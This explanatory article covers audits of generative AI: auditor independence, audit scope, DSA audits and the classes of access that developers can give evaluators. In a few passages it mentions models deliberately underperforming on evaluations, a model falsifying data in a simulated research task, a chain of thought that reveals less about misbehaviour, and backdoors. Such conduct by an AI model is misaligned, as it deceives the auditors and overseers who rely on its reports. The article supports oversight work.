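# Auditing generative AI: what audits can examine and what access they need

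## What is an audit of a generative AI system?

An audit of a generative AI system is a structured check of the system, or of the company that develops it, against stated claims or criteria. It ends in a reasoned conclusion about whether the claims hold or how far the company meets the criteria. Generative AI systems, such as the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, produce text, images, code or other content on request. Audits have long been routine in finance, healthcare and food safety, but not in AI, where people in the field still disagree about basic matters, including what the word "audit" covers.

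Every audit has an auditor, an audited company, a claim or criterion, evidence and a conclusion. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot give meaningful help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. The auditor gathers evidence on this claim, such as the developer's test results, new tests, documents on the model's safeguards, and perhaps interviews with the staff who ran the tests. In the conclusion, the auditor states whether the evidence supports the claim, for which version of the model, and with how much confidence.

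Audits in other industries have much the same structure. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit* describes a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria. For AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) allows two kinds of criteria: auditors can check a company's own statements for accuracy, and they can check for compliance with outside standards. American cars undergo both kinds of check, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Regulators test whether a car meets federal safety and emissions rules and whether the manufacturer's stated fuel economy is accurate. For AI, there are many company statements to check but, so far, few technical standards.

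*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit more narrowly, requiring an identified target, stated expectations and the aim of holding someone accountable. Its survey of the academic literature excluded papers that study fairness or safety in the abstract, or that examine hypothetical models trained by their own researchers.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out an audit procedure in which the company first submits documents to show that it meets the criteria. The auditor reads them, asks for more documents or interviews where there are gaps, and forms an initial opinion. The auditor then checks whether the evidence is true. For example, the company might show the calculation behind a bias test result it submitted earlier. After this verification, the auditor reaches a final opinion and publishes a report, which can state what was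 in and out of scope, how independent the auditor is and what level of assurance the work supports.

### Who does the auditing

An auditor can be a team inside the developer, a firm the developer hires, or a body with no contract with the developer. The literature has no common names for these arrangements, and two papers can use the same word with opposite meanings. The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) has its own set of names and adds a "second party" category for cases such as a customer auditing its supplier.

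| Auditor | Cen and Alur | Birhane and colleagues | ISO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | internal | internal | first party |
| A firm that the developer hires | external | internal | third party, if it certifies |
| A regulator with no contract | third-party | external | third party |

A third-party auditor, in the sense closest to ISO's, is neither the developer nor its customer. It may work under contract to the developer or independently, and readers of its report should want to know which. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) compares auditors' incentives. Internal auditors know the product and have access to it, but they answer to private interests. Firms selected by the audited company have specialist skills but also a reason to be lenient, because they want to be selected again. Public bodies face public scrutiny but have less flexible resources.

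Auditors who have no contract with the company they audit are the most independent, but they often have the least access. Birhane and colleagues note that these auditors struggle to get the information a thorough investigation needs, and that companies may retaliate against them. Much of the argument over audit access arises because the people with the most access are rarely the most free to speak. Having outside evaluators work inside a developer, as under the agreements described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, is one attempt at a compromise.

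*Auditing of AI* (2024) requires the auditor to be operationally independent of the audited party in any audit, internal or external, so an engineer who checks her own model is doing quality control rather than auditing. A lot of published work fails this condition. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of how AI components fit together into systems, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor, and over half of the documents did not specify an auditor role. The review covers only one branch of auditing, so the proportions may not carry over to the rest, but they are a good reason to ask who carried out any audit a company announces.

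### From courtroom scores to chatbots

The first well-known audits in this field examined online platforms and classifiers (programs that sort people or things into categories or give them a score). The standard example is the news organisation ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, which means it had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. The developer replied that COMPAS was calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending in each group.

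Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, use the COMPAS dispute to show how much an audit's findings depend on its criterion. They report that a fairness-checking tool could validate both sides' claims, because each side had specified fairness differently. More access to COMPAS would not have settled the dispute, because someone still had to decide which error mattered.

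Academic audits multiplied in the following years. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 papers from 2018 to 2022 and found that only some audits led to the accountability their authors wanted. Legislators also took up the idea. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools before first use and every year after that, with a public summary.

In May 2023 the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society at Harvard University held three public conversations on what it called accountable technical oversight. The first, on 8 May, covered how generative AI changes the landscape of harms. The second, a week later, covered the balance between transparency and security in open research. The third, on 22 May, brought together the journalist Julia Angwin, who had led an investigative team at ProPublica, and Brandon Silverman, founder of the social media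 analytics tool CrowdTangle. Rumman Chowdhury, formerly head of Twitter's machine learning ethics team, moderated.

The announcement of that session, the Berkman Klein Center's *Enabling Accountable Technical Oversight of Generative AI*, called data access and external assessments and audits a critical part of oversight. It said the debate often focused only on passing laws, although journalists and civil society could do some of this work. The center's project page, *Responsible Generative AI*, said that many proposed regulations already relied on technical auditing and data access, but that it was unclear what had changed with generative AI or what technical capabilities people outside the industry would need.

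### What there is to look at

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Image and video generators often work differently, but they also have training data, learned numbers and a product built around them.

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Later training, often called post-training or fine-tuning, uses example answers, ratings and tasks with checkable results to turn this text predictor into an assistant. Models learn to refuse harmful requests largely at this stage. During training, the developer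 saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Brundage and colleagues note that checkpoints let an evaluator follow how capabilities and behaviours develop. Because several copies exist, it is also important in any audit to establish whether the auditor tested the one that the public uses.

While a model processes an input it computes intermediate values, its activations. At the end of that computation it has a raw score for each token, known as a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. With *z* for a token's score and *T* for a setting called temperature, the usual formula is:

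probability of token *i* = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) ÷ the sum of exp(*zⱼ* / *T*) over all tokens *j*

If a model can answer only "yes", with a score of 2, or "no", with a score of 0, it answers "yes" about 88 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, 98 per cent at 0.5 and 73 per cent at 2. An auditor can tell these cases apart by looking at the token probabilities, but not by reading a single "yes" on a screen.

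Many recent models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer and that developers often hide from ordinary users. Brundage and colleagues observe that it can reveal capabilities and risks that do not appear in the answer.

People use a deployed system, and the model is only one part of it. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user's message. Filters, often separate AI models, check requests and answers and block some of them. Tools let the model search the web, run code or open files, and logs record what happened. A filter may block a dangerous answer that the model gives when tested alone, while a model that seems harmless in conversation may do damage once it has tools. An auditor therefore has to state which parts were tested. An outsider's access can range from the system's answers alone (black-box access) to the model's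 weights (white-box access).

### Why generative models are harder to audit than classifiers

A hiring or credit classifier takes a fixed set of fields and returns a score. An auditor can run it on a few thousand past applicants and count how many it selects from each group. Birhane and colleagues give the four-fifths rule as an example of a precise standard for hiring tools. Under this rule, each group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's rate is 70 per cent of the men's, so the tool fails the standard. People can argue about whether this is the right test, but the result is easy to calculate.

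Auditors cannot test every prompt that a system accepting free text might receive. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of twenty tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. The outputs are also open-ended, so a person or another model must read each one and judge whether it is harmful, and judges do not always agree.

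Random sampling also makes auditing harder, because the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a prompt once in a thousand tries, an auditor who tries the prompt a hundred times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor would need to try that one prompt roughly 3,000 times.

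Vadlamani and colleagues point out that teachers writing lesson plans and programmers writing software may use the same model. An average over all uses can hide bad behaviour in one of them. They also think that safety lacks the kind of specification that fairness rules supply, and that much research still relies on researchers recognising unsafe behaviour when they see it. An auditor of a chatbot may therefore have to define what counts as unsafe before testing it.

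Finally, developers change generative AI systems all the time by adjusting models, prompts and filters. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose attaching conditions to each finding, so that it lapses when an assumption behind it stops being true. A yearly audit, which New York's law requires for hiring tools, would leave a chatbot unexamined through many changes. Classifiers share the problems described in this section, but to a much smaller degree. The people they score change over time, and COMPAS led to a long dispute even though its output is simple.

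### Evaluations, red teaming and monitoring

Evaluations, red teaming and monitoring are often mistaken for audits. An evaluation measures some property of a model or system, for instance with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. Monitoring means watching a system over time, usually while people are using it.

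Evaluations, red teaming and monitoring all supply evidence to an audit. An evaluation result needs context: if a model answers 60 per cent of a set of virology questions correctly, that score supports no conclusion about safety until someone has said what score would be worrying, whether the questions test anything a weapon-maker needs to know, and whether the testers tried hard enough to get the model's best performance. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a checklist for this missing context, which includes what the evaluation covered, what the company kept from the auditor, how much time and computing power were available, which conflicts of interest exist and which changes would make the result obsolete. Red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none, since a team may find nothing only because it ran out of time or ideas. Monitoring can detect changes that invalidate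 an earlier conclusion.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts the work of outside assessors into three types by the function it serves for the developer.

In confirmation, assessors check the developer's own work. They may rerun its tests, especially where a model has scored just below a danger threshold. They may also review the method, asking for example whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving, or go through the whole argument from test results to the decision to release. Rerun results can vary because models are random and sensitive to small changes in wording. Reruns also need a near-identical model version and full documentation, which the Forum concedes are often difficult to get. A review on paper shows how safeguards were designed to work, which may not be how they work in operation.

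Robustness means testing the same safety claims with different methods, which the assessor chooses. It includes adversarial testing, where the assessor tries to get past a model's safeguards as an attacker would. This can expose a mistake in the developer's own tests that an exact rerun would repeat.

Supplementation brings in expertise or staff that the developer lacks, such as specialists who design a test for a narrow scientific field. The Forum describes this work as building specialised assessments or adding capacity more than evaluating safety claims. It can produce excellent evidence, but an assessor who only designs a test and hands over the score has not carried out an audit, because they have reached no conclusion about a claim.

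## What can an audit examine?

An auditor can examine a model, the deployed system around it, an application that another company has built on it, or the company that developed it. Suppose a hospital pays for access to a language model and uses it to build a tool that drafts discharge letters. An auditor of the model would measure how often it invents facts. An auditor of the deployed system would test the model together with the developer's filters and standing instructions. An auditor of the application would give the tool realistic patient notes and check whether doctors catch its mistakes. An auditor of the developer would ask who judged the model fit for release and what they knew about its errors. The same model could do well in one of these audits and badly in another.

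### Governance, model and application audits

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes a three-layer auditing scheme that draws on audits of IT management, computer scientists' testing of models, and product certification.

Governance audits examine the developer. The auditor checks whether the developer's management and quality controls would catch the risks of language models, compiles a dated record of the model's design choices, training data and tests, and maps who is responsible for what. Mökander and colleagues give an example from image recognition, in which researchers found that commercial gender classifiers made more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The vendors improved their products soon after the findings were published, which suggests that they could have done better earlier and that their risk management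 had failed. Testing the classifiers would have revealed the errors, but not why the vendors had not looked for them.

Model audits take place after a model's initial training and before anyone adapts it to a particular use. The auditor does not yet know how people will use the model, so the scheme concentrates on properties that carry over to many uses and that existing tools can measure. These include general performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, resistance to attempts to extract training data, and truthfulness. For truthfulness, an auditor could run TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 subject areas, and get a percentage score. The hospital could learn little about discharge letters from a high score, because a model that does well on the benchmark may still be unreliable in a specialised field.

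Application audits have two parts. The auditor first checks that the product's purpose is lawful and within the uses the developer intended. The auditor then examines how the outputs affect users, social groups and the environment, regardless of the product's purpose and design, before launch and continuously afterwards.

Each layer of auditing produces information that another layer uses. The hospital's application auditor learns from the governance audit which uses the developer allows, and from the model audit which weaknesses the model is known to have. The auditor then checks whether the hospital designed the tool around those weaknesses. If the model often garbles dosages, for example, the tool should copy doses from the patient's record rather than let the model write them. The developer receives logs from the tool in use and can correct the model and its documentation. The next governance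 audit checks whether the developer has a process for using such feedback.

Mökander and colleagues argue against auditing only applications, even though that is where people get hurt, because some problems are easier to fix at the source. A hospital that uses a model, for example, cannot repair its training data. They based their scheme on 126 documents and more than 20 interviews but did not test it on a developer. They would require governance and model audits but use application audits selectively, so feedback from many products might never reach the developer. The scheme also fits a developer's own chatbot poorly, because the model audit comes before the product is finished and application audits mainly cover products that others build.

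### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues leave out companies that only deploy other people's models, such as the hospital, but examine much more of the developer. They focus on frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best available. They reason that an improvement to one such model benefits every product built on it.

They select risks by asking whether the harm can be linked directly to what the company did or failed to do, which gives four categories. The table includes their reading of how far each category is covered by developers' own safety policies, two American state laws (California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

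| Risk category | Examples | Company policies | State laws | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud | partly | partly | fully |
| Unintended system behaviour | an AI system permanently deletes critical files | partly | partly | fully |
| Information security | theft of model weights or user data | fully | fully | fully |
| Emergent social harms | emotional dependence, encouragement of self-harm | partly | no | partly |

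An auditor who checked only for compliance with the two state laws would therefore have no criterion for judging whether a chatbot worsens a user's mental illness.

Brundage and colleagues compared the categories with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The categories covered everything except incidents involving other kinds of AI, such as Waymo's self-driving cars, and incidents without very significant harm, such as invented citations in a machine learning book. This is limited evidence that the categories are complete, because the database contains only events that somebody noticed and reported, and slow or diffuse harms seldom produce an event. The team deliberately left out what it calls structural risks, including the gradual loss of human skills and a reliance on AI that makes society cope worse with power cuts.

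Brundage and colleagues want auditors to combine three lenses within the company: models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. Mökander and colleagues have no layer for hardware. Training and running large models takes a great deal of computing power, so records of how a company uses its chips can reveal unannounced training runs or internal deployments. If a developer could account for only 70 per cent of its chips' working hours, an auditor would want to know what the chips did in the rest. The gap might come from poor bookkeeping or an attempt to mislead. The governance lens covers decision-making, incident response, safety culture and the division of responsibility. It also helps auditors judge other evidence, because a document is easier to assess when they know who wrote it and under what pressure.

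### Abstraction errors

The main argument for this breadth is that an auditor can assess part of a company correctly and still misjudge the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues describe four forms of this "abstraction error", in which the auditor treats a partial or simplified object as sufficient for judging the overall risk.

Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and taking it as typical. A developer usually has many systems, such as checkpoints, research models, previews for partners, and versions adapted for one customer. For example, an auditor might find the public chatbot well controlled while staff use an internal coding agent that has fewer safeguards and can change the company's own software. The audit report would be accurate, but a reader who took it as an assessment of the whole company would be misled.

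Configuration drift occurs when the system around a model changes but the model stays the same. Suppose a filter gives each request a danger score from 0 to 1 and blocks everything above 0.5. If users complain about false alarms and the developer raises the limit to 0.8, requests that score between 0.5 and 0.8 will get through, even though the model's weights are identical to those the auditor tested. Adding a tool or changing which model answers which users can have a similar effect. The auditor may also have tested a staging copy whose settings never matched the public product.

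Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. An AI office assistant might have one tool that looks up customer records and another that sends email. Each tool works properly when tested alone, but together they allow the assistant to email one customer's records to another customer. Testing components separately can overstate risk too, when strong controls contain a model that looks dangerous on its own.

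The fourth form, boundary mismatch, concerns security. A developer may protect its public service with logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring but leave the servers that store its weights much less secure. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the public service's safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen. An auditor who examined only the public service would have no reason to notice the weaker defences behind it.

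### What breadth costs

Current outside assessments cover much less than a whole company. Brundage and colleagues found that they mostly examine technical systems, often just models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) focuses on critical safety capabilities and mitigations, a much narrower scope than an audit of a company's conduct.

An audit with a narrow scope can examine its subject in more depth. Four risk categories and three lenses make twelve combinations. An audit team with 1,000 working hours could give each combination about 83 hours, or roughly two weeks of one person's time, and would have to divide those hours among the developer's many systems. If the team instead spent all 1,000 hours on whether one model helps people make biological weapons, it would probably learn more about that question. Brundage and colleagues accept that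 costs rise with the confidence an audit aims for.

Vague criteria are another danger, as the first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) illustrate. The DSA requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess their compliance. Nineteen providers published the first reports at the end of 2024. Holznagel (2025) read most of them for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* and found them unambitious. The accounting firm EY, which audited Facebook, copied the text of the law as its criteria and added Meta's own definitions where Meta had them. Its contract excluded opinions on legal interpretation. For example, the DSA requires platforms to act against users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content, which Facebook defines as at least seven infringements in a year. An auditor who accepts that threshold without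 question is only testing whether Facebook follows its own rule.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, views such definitions more favourably, as a common and important way to clarify what the law requires. Published definitions give critics something to dispute, and Holznagel also counts them among the useful parts of the reports. But someone other than the platform still has to judge whether seven is a reasonable number.

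Holznagel also found that EY's audit of Facebook and KPMG's audit of TikTok skipped several provisions that the European Commission was investigating, including the duty to assess systemic risks. EY described its tests of Facebook abstractly, and Holznagel saw no sign of large-scale testing. EY's report on YouTube gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms, although the law requires auditors to have the expertise to audit algorithms and gives them access to the relevant data.

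FTI Consulting's audit of X, done under the same law, shows that broad audits don't always turn into paperwork. It covered the risk assessment that the Commission was investigating, used readability tests to judge whether X's terms were clear, and reported many failures to comply, though X may simply comply less than its rivals. One report is thin evidence, but it suggests that the other auditors could have done more with the same vague rules.

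These audits will soon matter for generative AI. The European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT now counts as a very large online search engine. Search Engine Journal gave the reported audience of ChatGPT's search function as about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, against a threshold of 45 million, and listed a yearly independent audit among the new duties. It is still uncertain how much of the chatbot an auditor will examine. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many questions to remain open until the Commission begins supervision.

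Expertise is also scarce. Mökander and colleagues note that governance audits need people who understand corporate management, model audits need machine learning specialists, and application audits need experts in the relevant field. They add that one organisation may not have all three. Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire subcontractors, but that helps only if enough specialists exist. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) singled out the supply of qualified auditors as a problem for the plan. The lead auditor would also have to combine the specialists' findings into one judgement about the company, and Brundage and colleagues say the field still needs a standard method for doing this.

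The abstraction errors show that a narrow audit cannot justify a broad verdict, but they do not imply that every audit must examine everything. An auditor who reports on one checkpoint in one configuration, and claims nothing more, has not made an abstraction error. Brundage and colleagues allow individual audits to specialise, as long as the conclusions explain how the part relates to the whole company and the audits together cover all of it. A sensible first step would be to list all of the developer's systems, with the access and safeguards of each. This takes far less work than testing them all, and it would help the auditor decide where to focus the testing.

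### Harms that a focus on severe risks can miss

Even a whole-company audit can miss a harm that nobody included in its scope. Discrimination is the clearest example. It could count as unintended behaviour in Brundage and colleagues' scheme, but their examples of that category are accidents such as deleted files, whereas discrimination often consists of small disadvantages spread over many people. If a screening tool wrongly rejects 1% of a million applicants from some group, 10,000 people lose a chance at a job, and few of them will learn why.

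Developers' own reports give little detail about their models' social impacts. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders, on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A report scored 0 if it didn't mention a topic and 3 if it gave enough detail to interpret the results. Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64. The difference is probably exaggerated, because the team found outside studies by searching for each topic. Outside researchers were therefore not scored on topics they ignored, while developers got a zero for them.

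Developers' scores were also low in absolute terms. On privacy, OpenAI averaged 0.47 and Anthropic 0.11. Only about 8 per cent of developers' reports mentioned data and moderation labour. An interviewee at a for-profit developer said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and that "it's something we downplay".

Reuel and colleagues excluded evaluations that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research carried out with developers, because these covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. Evaluators with special access thus seem to concentrate on severe risks, while outsiders do much of the work on bias. Outsiders can learn a good deal about bias by querying a model, but querying won't reveal how much energy its training used or what the data labellers earned, because the developer holds those records.

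Privacy fits more clearly into Brundage and colleagues' scheme, which treats stolen user data and models that leak personal details as information security risks. But a model can also correctly guess sensitive facts about its user, and Mökander and colleagues think auditors can check some of this risk only in a finished application. They say much the same about discrimination, because what counts as unjust depends on the setting and the country. An audit of only the developer would miss the hospital or employer where the harm occurs. Brundage and colleagues call for separate assessments of high-risk uses alongside their audits, but do not explain how these would work.

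The DSA covers a different list of risks. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that OpenAI has until January 2027 to assess and reduce ChatGPT's risks to fundamental rights, minors, users' well-being, elections and public security, as well as the spread of illegal content. Fundamental rights in EU law include privacy and freedom from discrimination. The theft of model weights does not obviously fit any of these categories.

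## What kinds of access can a developer give?

An auditor can use only the evidence that the developer provides or that outsiders can collect themselves. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) sorted access into classes in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software and security testing and added a class of their own, outside-the-box access.

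An auditor with black-box access can send their own inputs to the system and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the system's inner workings, such as token probabilities or some activations. White-box access lets the auditor fine-tune the model and inspect everything inside it, including its weights, activations and gradients (numbers that measure how a small change in an input or a weight would change the output). Outside-the-box access gives the auditor information about how the developer built and deployed the system.

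| Access | What the auditor holds | Tests it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | a way to send inputs and see outputs | benchmarks, manual red teaming, automated attacks that work by trial and error |
| Grey-box | the same, plus some internal signals | the same, plus attacks guided by token probabilities, if the auditor gets those |
| White-box | weights, activations, gradients, the ability to fine-tune | all of the above, plus attacks guided by gradients, study of the model's internal computation, and further training to bring out hidden abilities |
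| Outside-the-box | code, training data, documentation, deployment details, internal test results | review of the developer's methods and data, and new tests aimed at gaps in the developer's own |

Grey-box access includes black-box access, and white-box access includes both. Outside-the-box access is separate from these three. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access but may know nothing about its training data, and an auditor could read every internal test report without prompting the model. OpenAI lists methodology reviews among its three forms of external testing. In these reviews, outsiders assess how the company evaluates and interprets risk, which they can do mostly from documents.

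Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, a form of grey-box access that is close to white-box. The auditor can run any analysis on the model indirectly, for instance through an interface to the developer's servers, but cannot copy the weights. In their comparison, this allows every test that white-box access does. A developer worried about theft could therefore withhold the weights and still allow the most thorough tests.

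### Why two "black-box" audits can differ

Researchers disagree about what belongs in each class. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) follows the 2024 definitions of the first three classes but sorts several items differently from Brundage and colleagues, who published in the same month.

| What the auditor gets | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
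|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | grey-box | grey-box | grey-box |
| Raw chain of thought | not in the definitions | black-box | grey-box |
| Helpful-only model | not in the definitions | black-box | outside-the-box |
| Fine-tuning on the auditor's own data | white-box | grey-box | outside-the-box |

Fine-tuning thus falls into a different class in each paper. Readers learn very little from an audit report that names only the class, so a report would be more useful if it listed the specific items of access.

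The raw chain of thought is the model's full reasoning text rather than a summary. When a model fails a hacking exercise, an auditor wants to know whether it tried and could not do it, declined to help, or deliberately did badly. All three may produce the same wrong answer. The reasoning text can help to tell them apart, but only as far as the model writes down what drives its behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. The same access may therefore be less useful for one model than for another.

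Access to token probabilities reduces the number of queries an auditor needs. If a model answers "yes" 88 per cent of the time, an auditor who can only count answers needs about 1,000 of them to estimate that rate to within two percentage points, while one who sees the token probabilities needs a single query. This works less well for long answers, because too many different texts can be harmful for an auditor to add up all their probabilities.

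An auditor who can switch off a chatbot's filters can measure what the underlying model does without them. If the chatbot gives usable answers to 2 of 100 harmful requests with its filters on, the model alone might be nearly harmless, or it might answer 40 of the 100, with the filters blocking the other 38. Repeating the requests with the filters off shows which is the case. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had tested OpenAI's models with the cyber filters disabled to measure their underlying capability. The institute had also deliberately given the models internet access to make the test conditions closer to those of a real attacker.

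Even with the filters off, most models refuse some harmful requests because they were trained to. A helpful-only model is a version that the developer trained without teaching it to refuse, so its failure on a dangerous task is better evidence that it lacks the ability. With fine-tuning access, auditors can try to produce a similar model themselves by training the model further on their own examples. A stronger form of this access lets them choose the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training and so determines what it learns. Charnock and colleagues classify this stronger form as white-box access.

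Auditors may also receive a single checkpoint or a whole series, and they need a series to follow how the model developed.

Rate limits, the caps on how many requests an auditor may send, can determine what an audit finds. The evaluator Apollo Research tested whether Astra would falsify data in a simulated research task. OpenAI reports that Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, and that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsification.

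Limited computing power also constrains auditors, since someone has to pay for each run of the model and for the tools and programs around it. Brundage and colleagues say that outside assessors generally have a fraction of a developer's computing budget, staff and specialised tools. Help from the developer's engineers can make up for some of this, for example when a test fails and the auditor cannot tell whether the model or the interface is at fault. Casper and colleagues count this help as a form of outside-the-box access.

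These details can make a large difference between two audits that Charnock and colleagues would both classify as black-box. Suppose one auditor has five working days with the public version of a chatbot, with its filters on and its reasoning hidden, and may send 500 requests a day. That allows ten tries at each of 250 prompts. A second auditor has 20 working days with a helpful-only version, can read its reasoning and turn off the filters, and may send 100,000 requests a day, which allows 8,000 tries at each prompt. If one of the prompts produces a dangerous answer once in a thousand tries, the first auditor has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it, and the second is almost certain to.

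### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues proposed a vocabulary to help developers, evaluators and policymakers specify more precisely what access they mean. It covers evaluations of dangerous capabilities, a narrower subject than a whole-company audit. It separates access to the model, information about the model, and time, which the older labels combine.

Model access ranges from none before release, through black-box and grey-box access, to white-box access. Developers can also share four kinds of information: training data, deployment settings, internal evaluations, and safety measures. Disclosure of each can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For internal evaluations, minimal disclosure might be a yes-or-no statement about the results. OpenAI once gave such a statement to METR, a non-profit evaluator, confirming that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own.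 Substantial disclosure adds the methods, sample sizes and margins of error, and comprehensive disclosure includes full reports and transcripts of the tests. The paper also contrasts access periods of about one to three weeks with longer ones, in which evaluators can design new tests, fix broken ones and run them again.

The paper combines these parts into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, with each higher level including everything in the one below. It matches them to three standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, with AL1 as the minimum.

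| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | queries before release, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, filters on or off | fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, choice of sampling method, token probabilities, the filters' responses | all activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, direct access to the filters |
| Information | topics in and left out of the training data, system prompt, the model's tools, statements about internal results, design and performance of the filters | non-public tool settings, detailed methods of internal evaluations | breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, rules on staff access |
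| Time | at least 20 business days | at least 20 business days | more than 20 business days |
| When it might fit | a minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | a significant jump in capability | a step change in capability, a release decision that depends on the results, or privacy tools good enough to protect the model |

The three dimensions do not replace one another, although Charnock and colleagues think that token probabilities can partly make up for a short window, because evaluators then need fewer samples. Some flaws, such as backdoors (hidden behaviours that particular inputs set off), remain very hard to find with black-box access, even with the full training data. A week is also too short to make use of a large set of documents.

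The levels are a clear improvement on "black-box" and "white-box", though their definitions are inconsistent in places. The paper describes AL1 as giving evaluators minimal time, too little to rerun tests or design their own, yet it sets the same minimum of 20 business days for AL1 and AL2. It also labels AL1 as minimal information, but the AL1 list includes the architecture and performance of the safety filters, which the paper elsewhere classes as substantial disclosure. Someone who hears only "AL1" could easily underestimate what the developer should provide.

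A more serious problem with the advice on when each level fits is that a developer has to choose the level before the evaluation, but the evaluation should help establish whether a model is a minor update or a big jump. If a developer wrongly believes that a new version is only slightly better than the last, and so offers AL1, the evaluators get the level of access that is least likely to reveal the mistake. The developer's own tests can inform the choice, but the external evaluation then depends on those tests. The paper also gives no measure that separates a "significant" jump from a step change.

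Charnock and colleagues believe that AL2 is clearly within reach for frontier developers today, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle any that remain. They also consider AL2 the current state of the art, since companies have granted fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over sampling and details of their filters. But these are separate precedents, several of them years old, and the paper cites no evaluation in which one evaluator had everything on the AL2 list. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators piloting white-box access on a closed model. They based the levels on public information and acknowledge that companies may have granted unreported access.

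### What evaluators have received

Actual access has mostly fallen short of AL1. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. A few received early or privileged access, usually through an API (an interface that lets programs send requests to the model). They rarely received it more than a few weeks before launch. The survey draws on published work and, where there was none, on the authors' own experience. Several authors work for evaluators, which gives them first-hand knowledge but also an interest in getting more access.

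The deepest access reported in the survey came in tests by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in pilots with METR and Apollo Research. Between them, these arrangements included the chain of thought, helpful-only models, limited non-public documents, private statements from the company on specific claims, and one staff interview. Evaluators sometimes saw the chain of thought only for a fixed set of examples, not for every answer. They rarely, if ever, received training data or access to the model's internals.

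Ordinary API access also caused practical problems for evaluators. Developers updated models during an evaluation, which made the earlier results useless, or switched to weaker versions when their servers were overloaded, without telling anyone. Developers also often declined to promise not to train on the evaluators' questions, so a later model might do well on a test because it had been trained on the questions.

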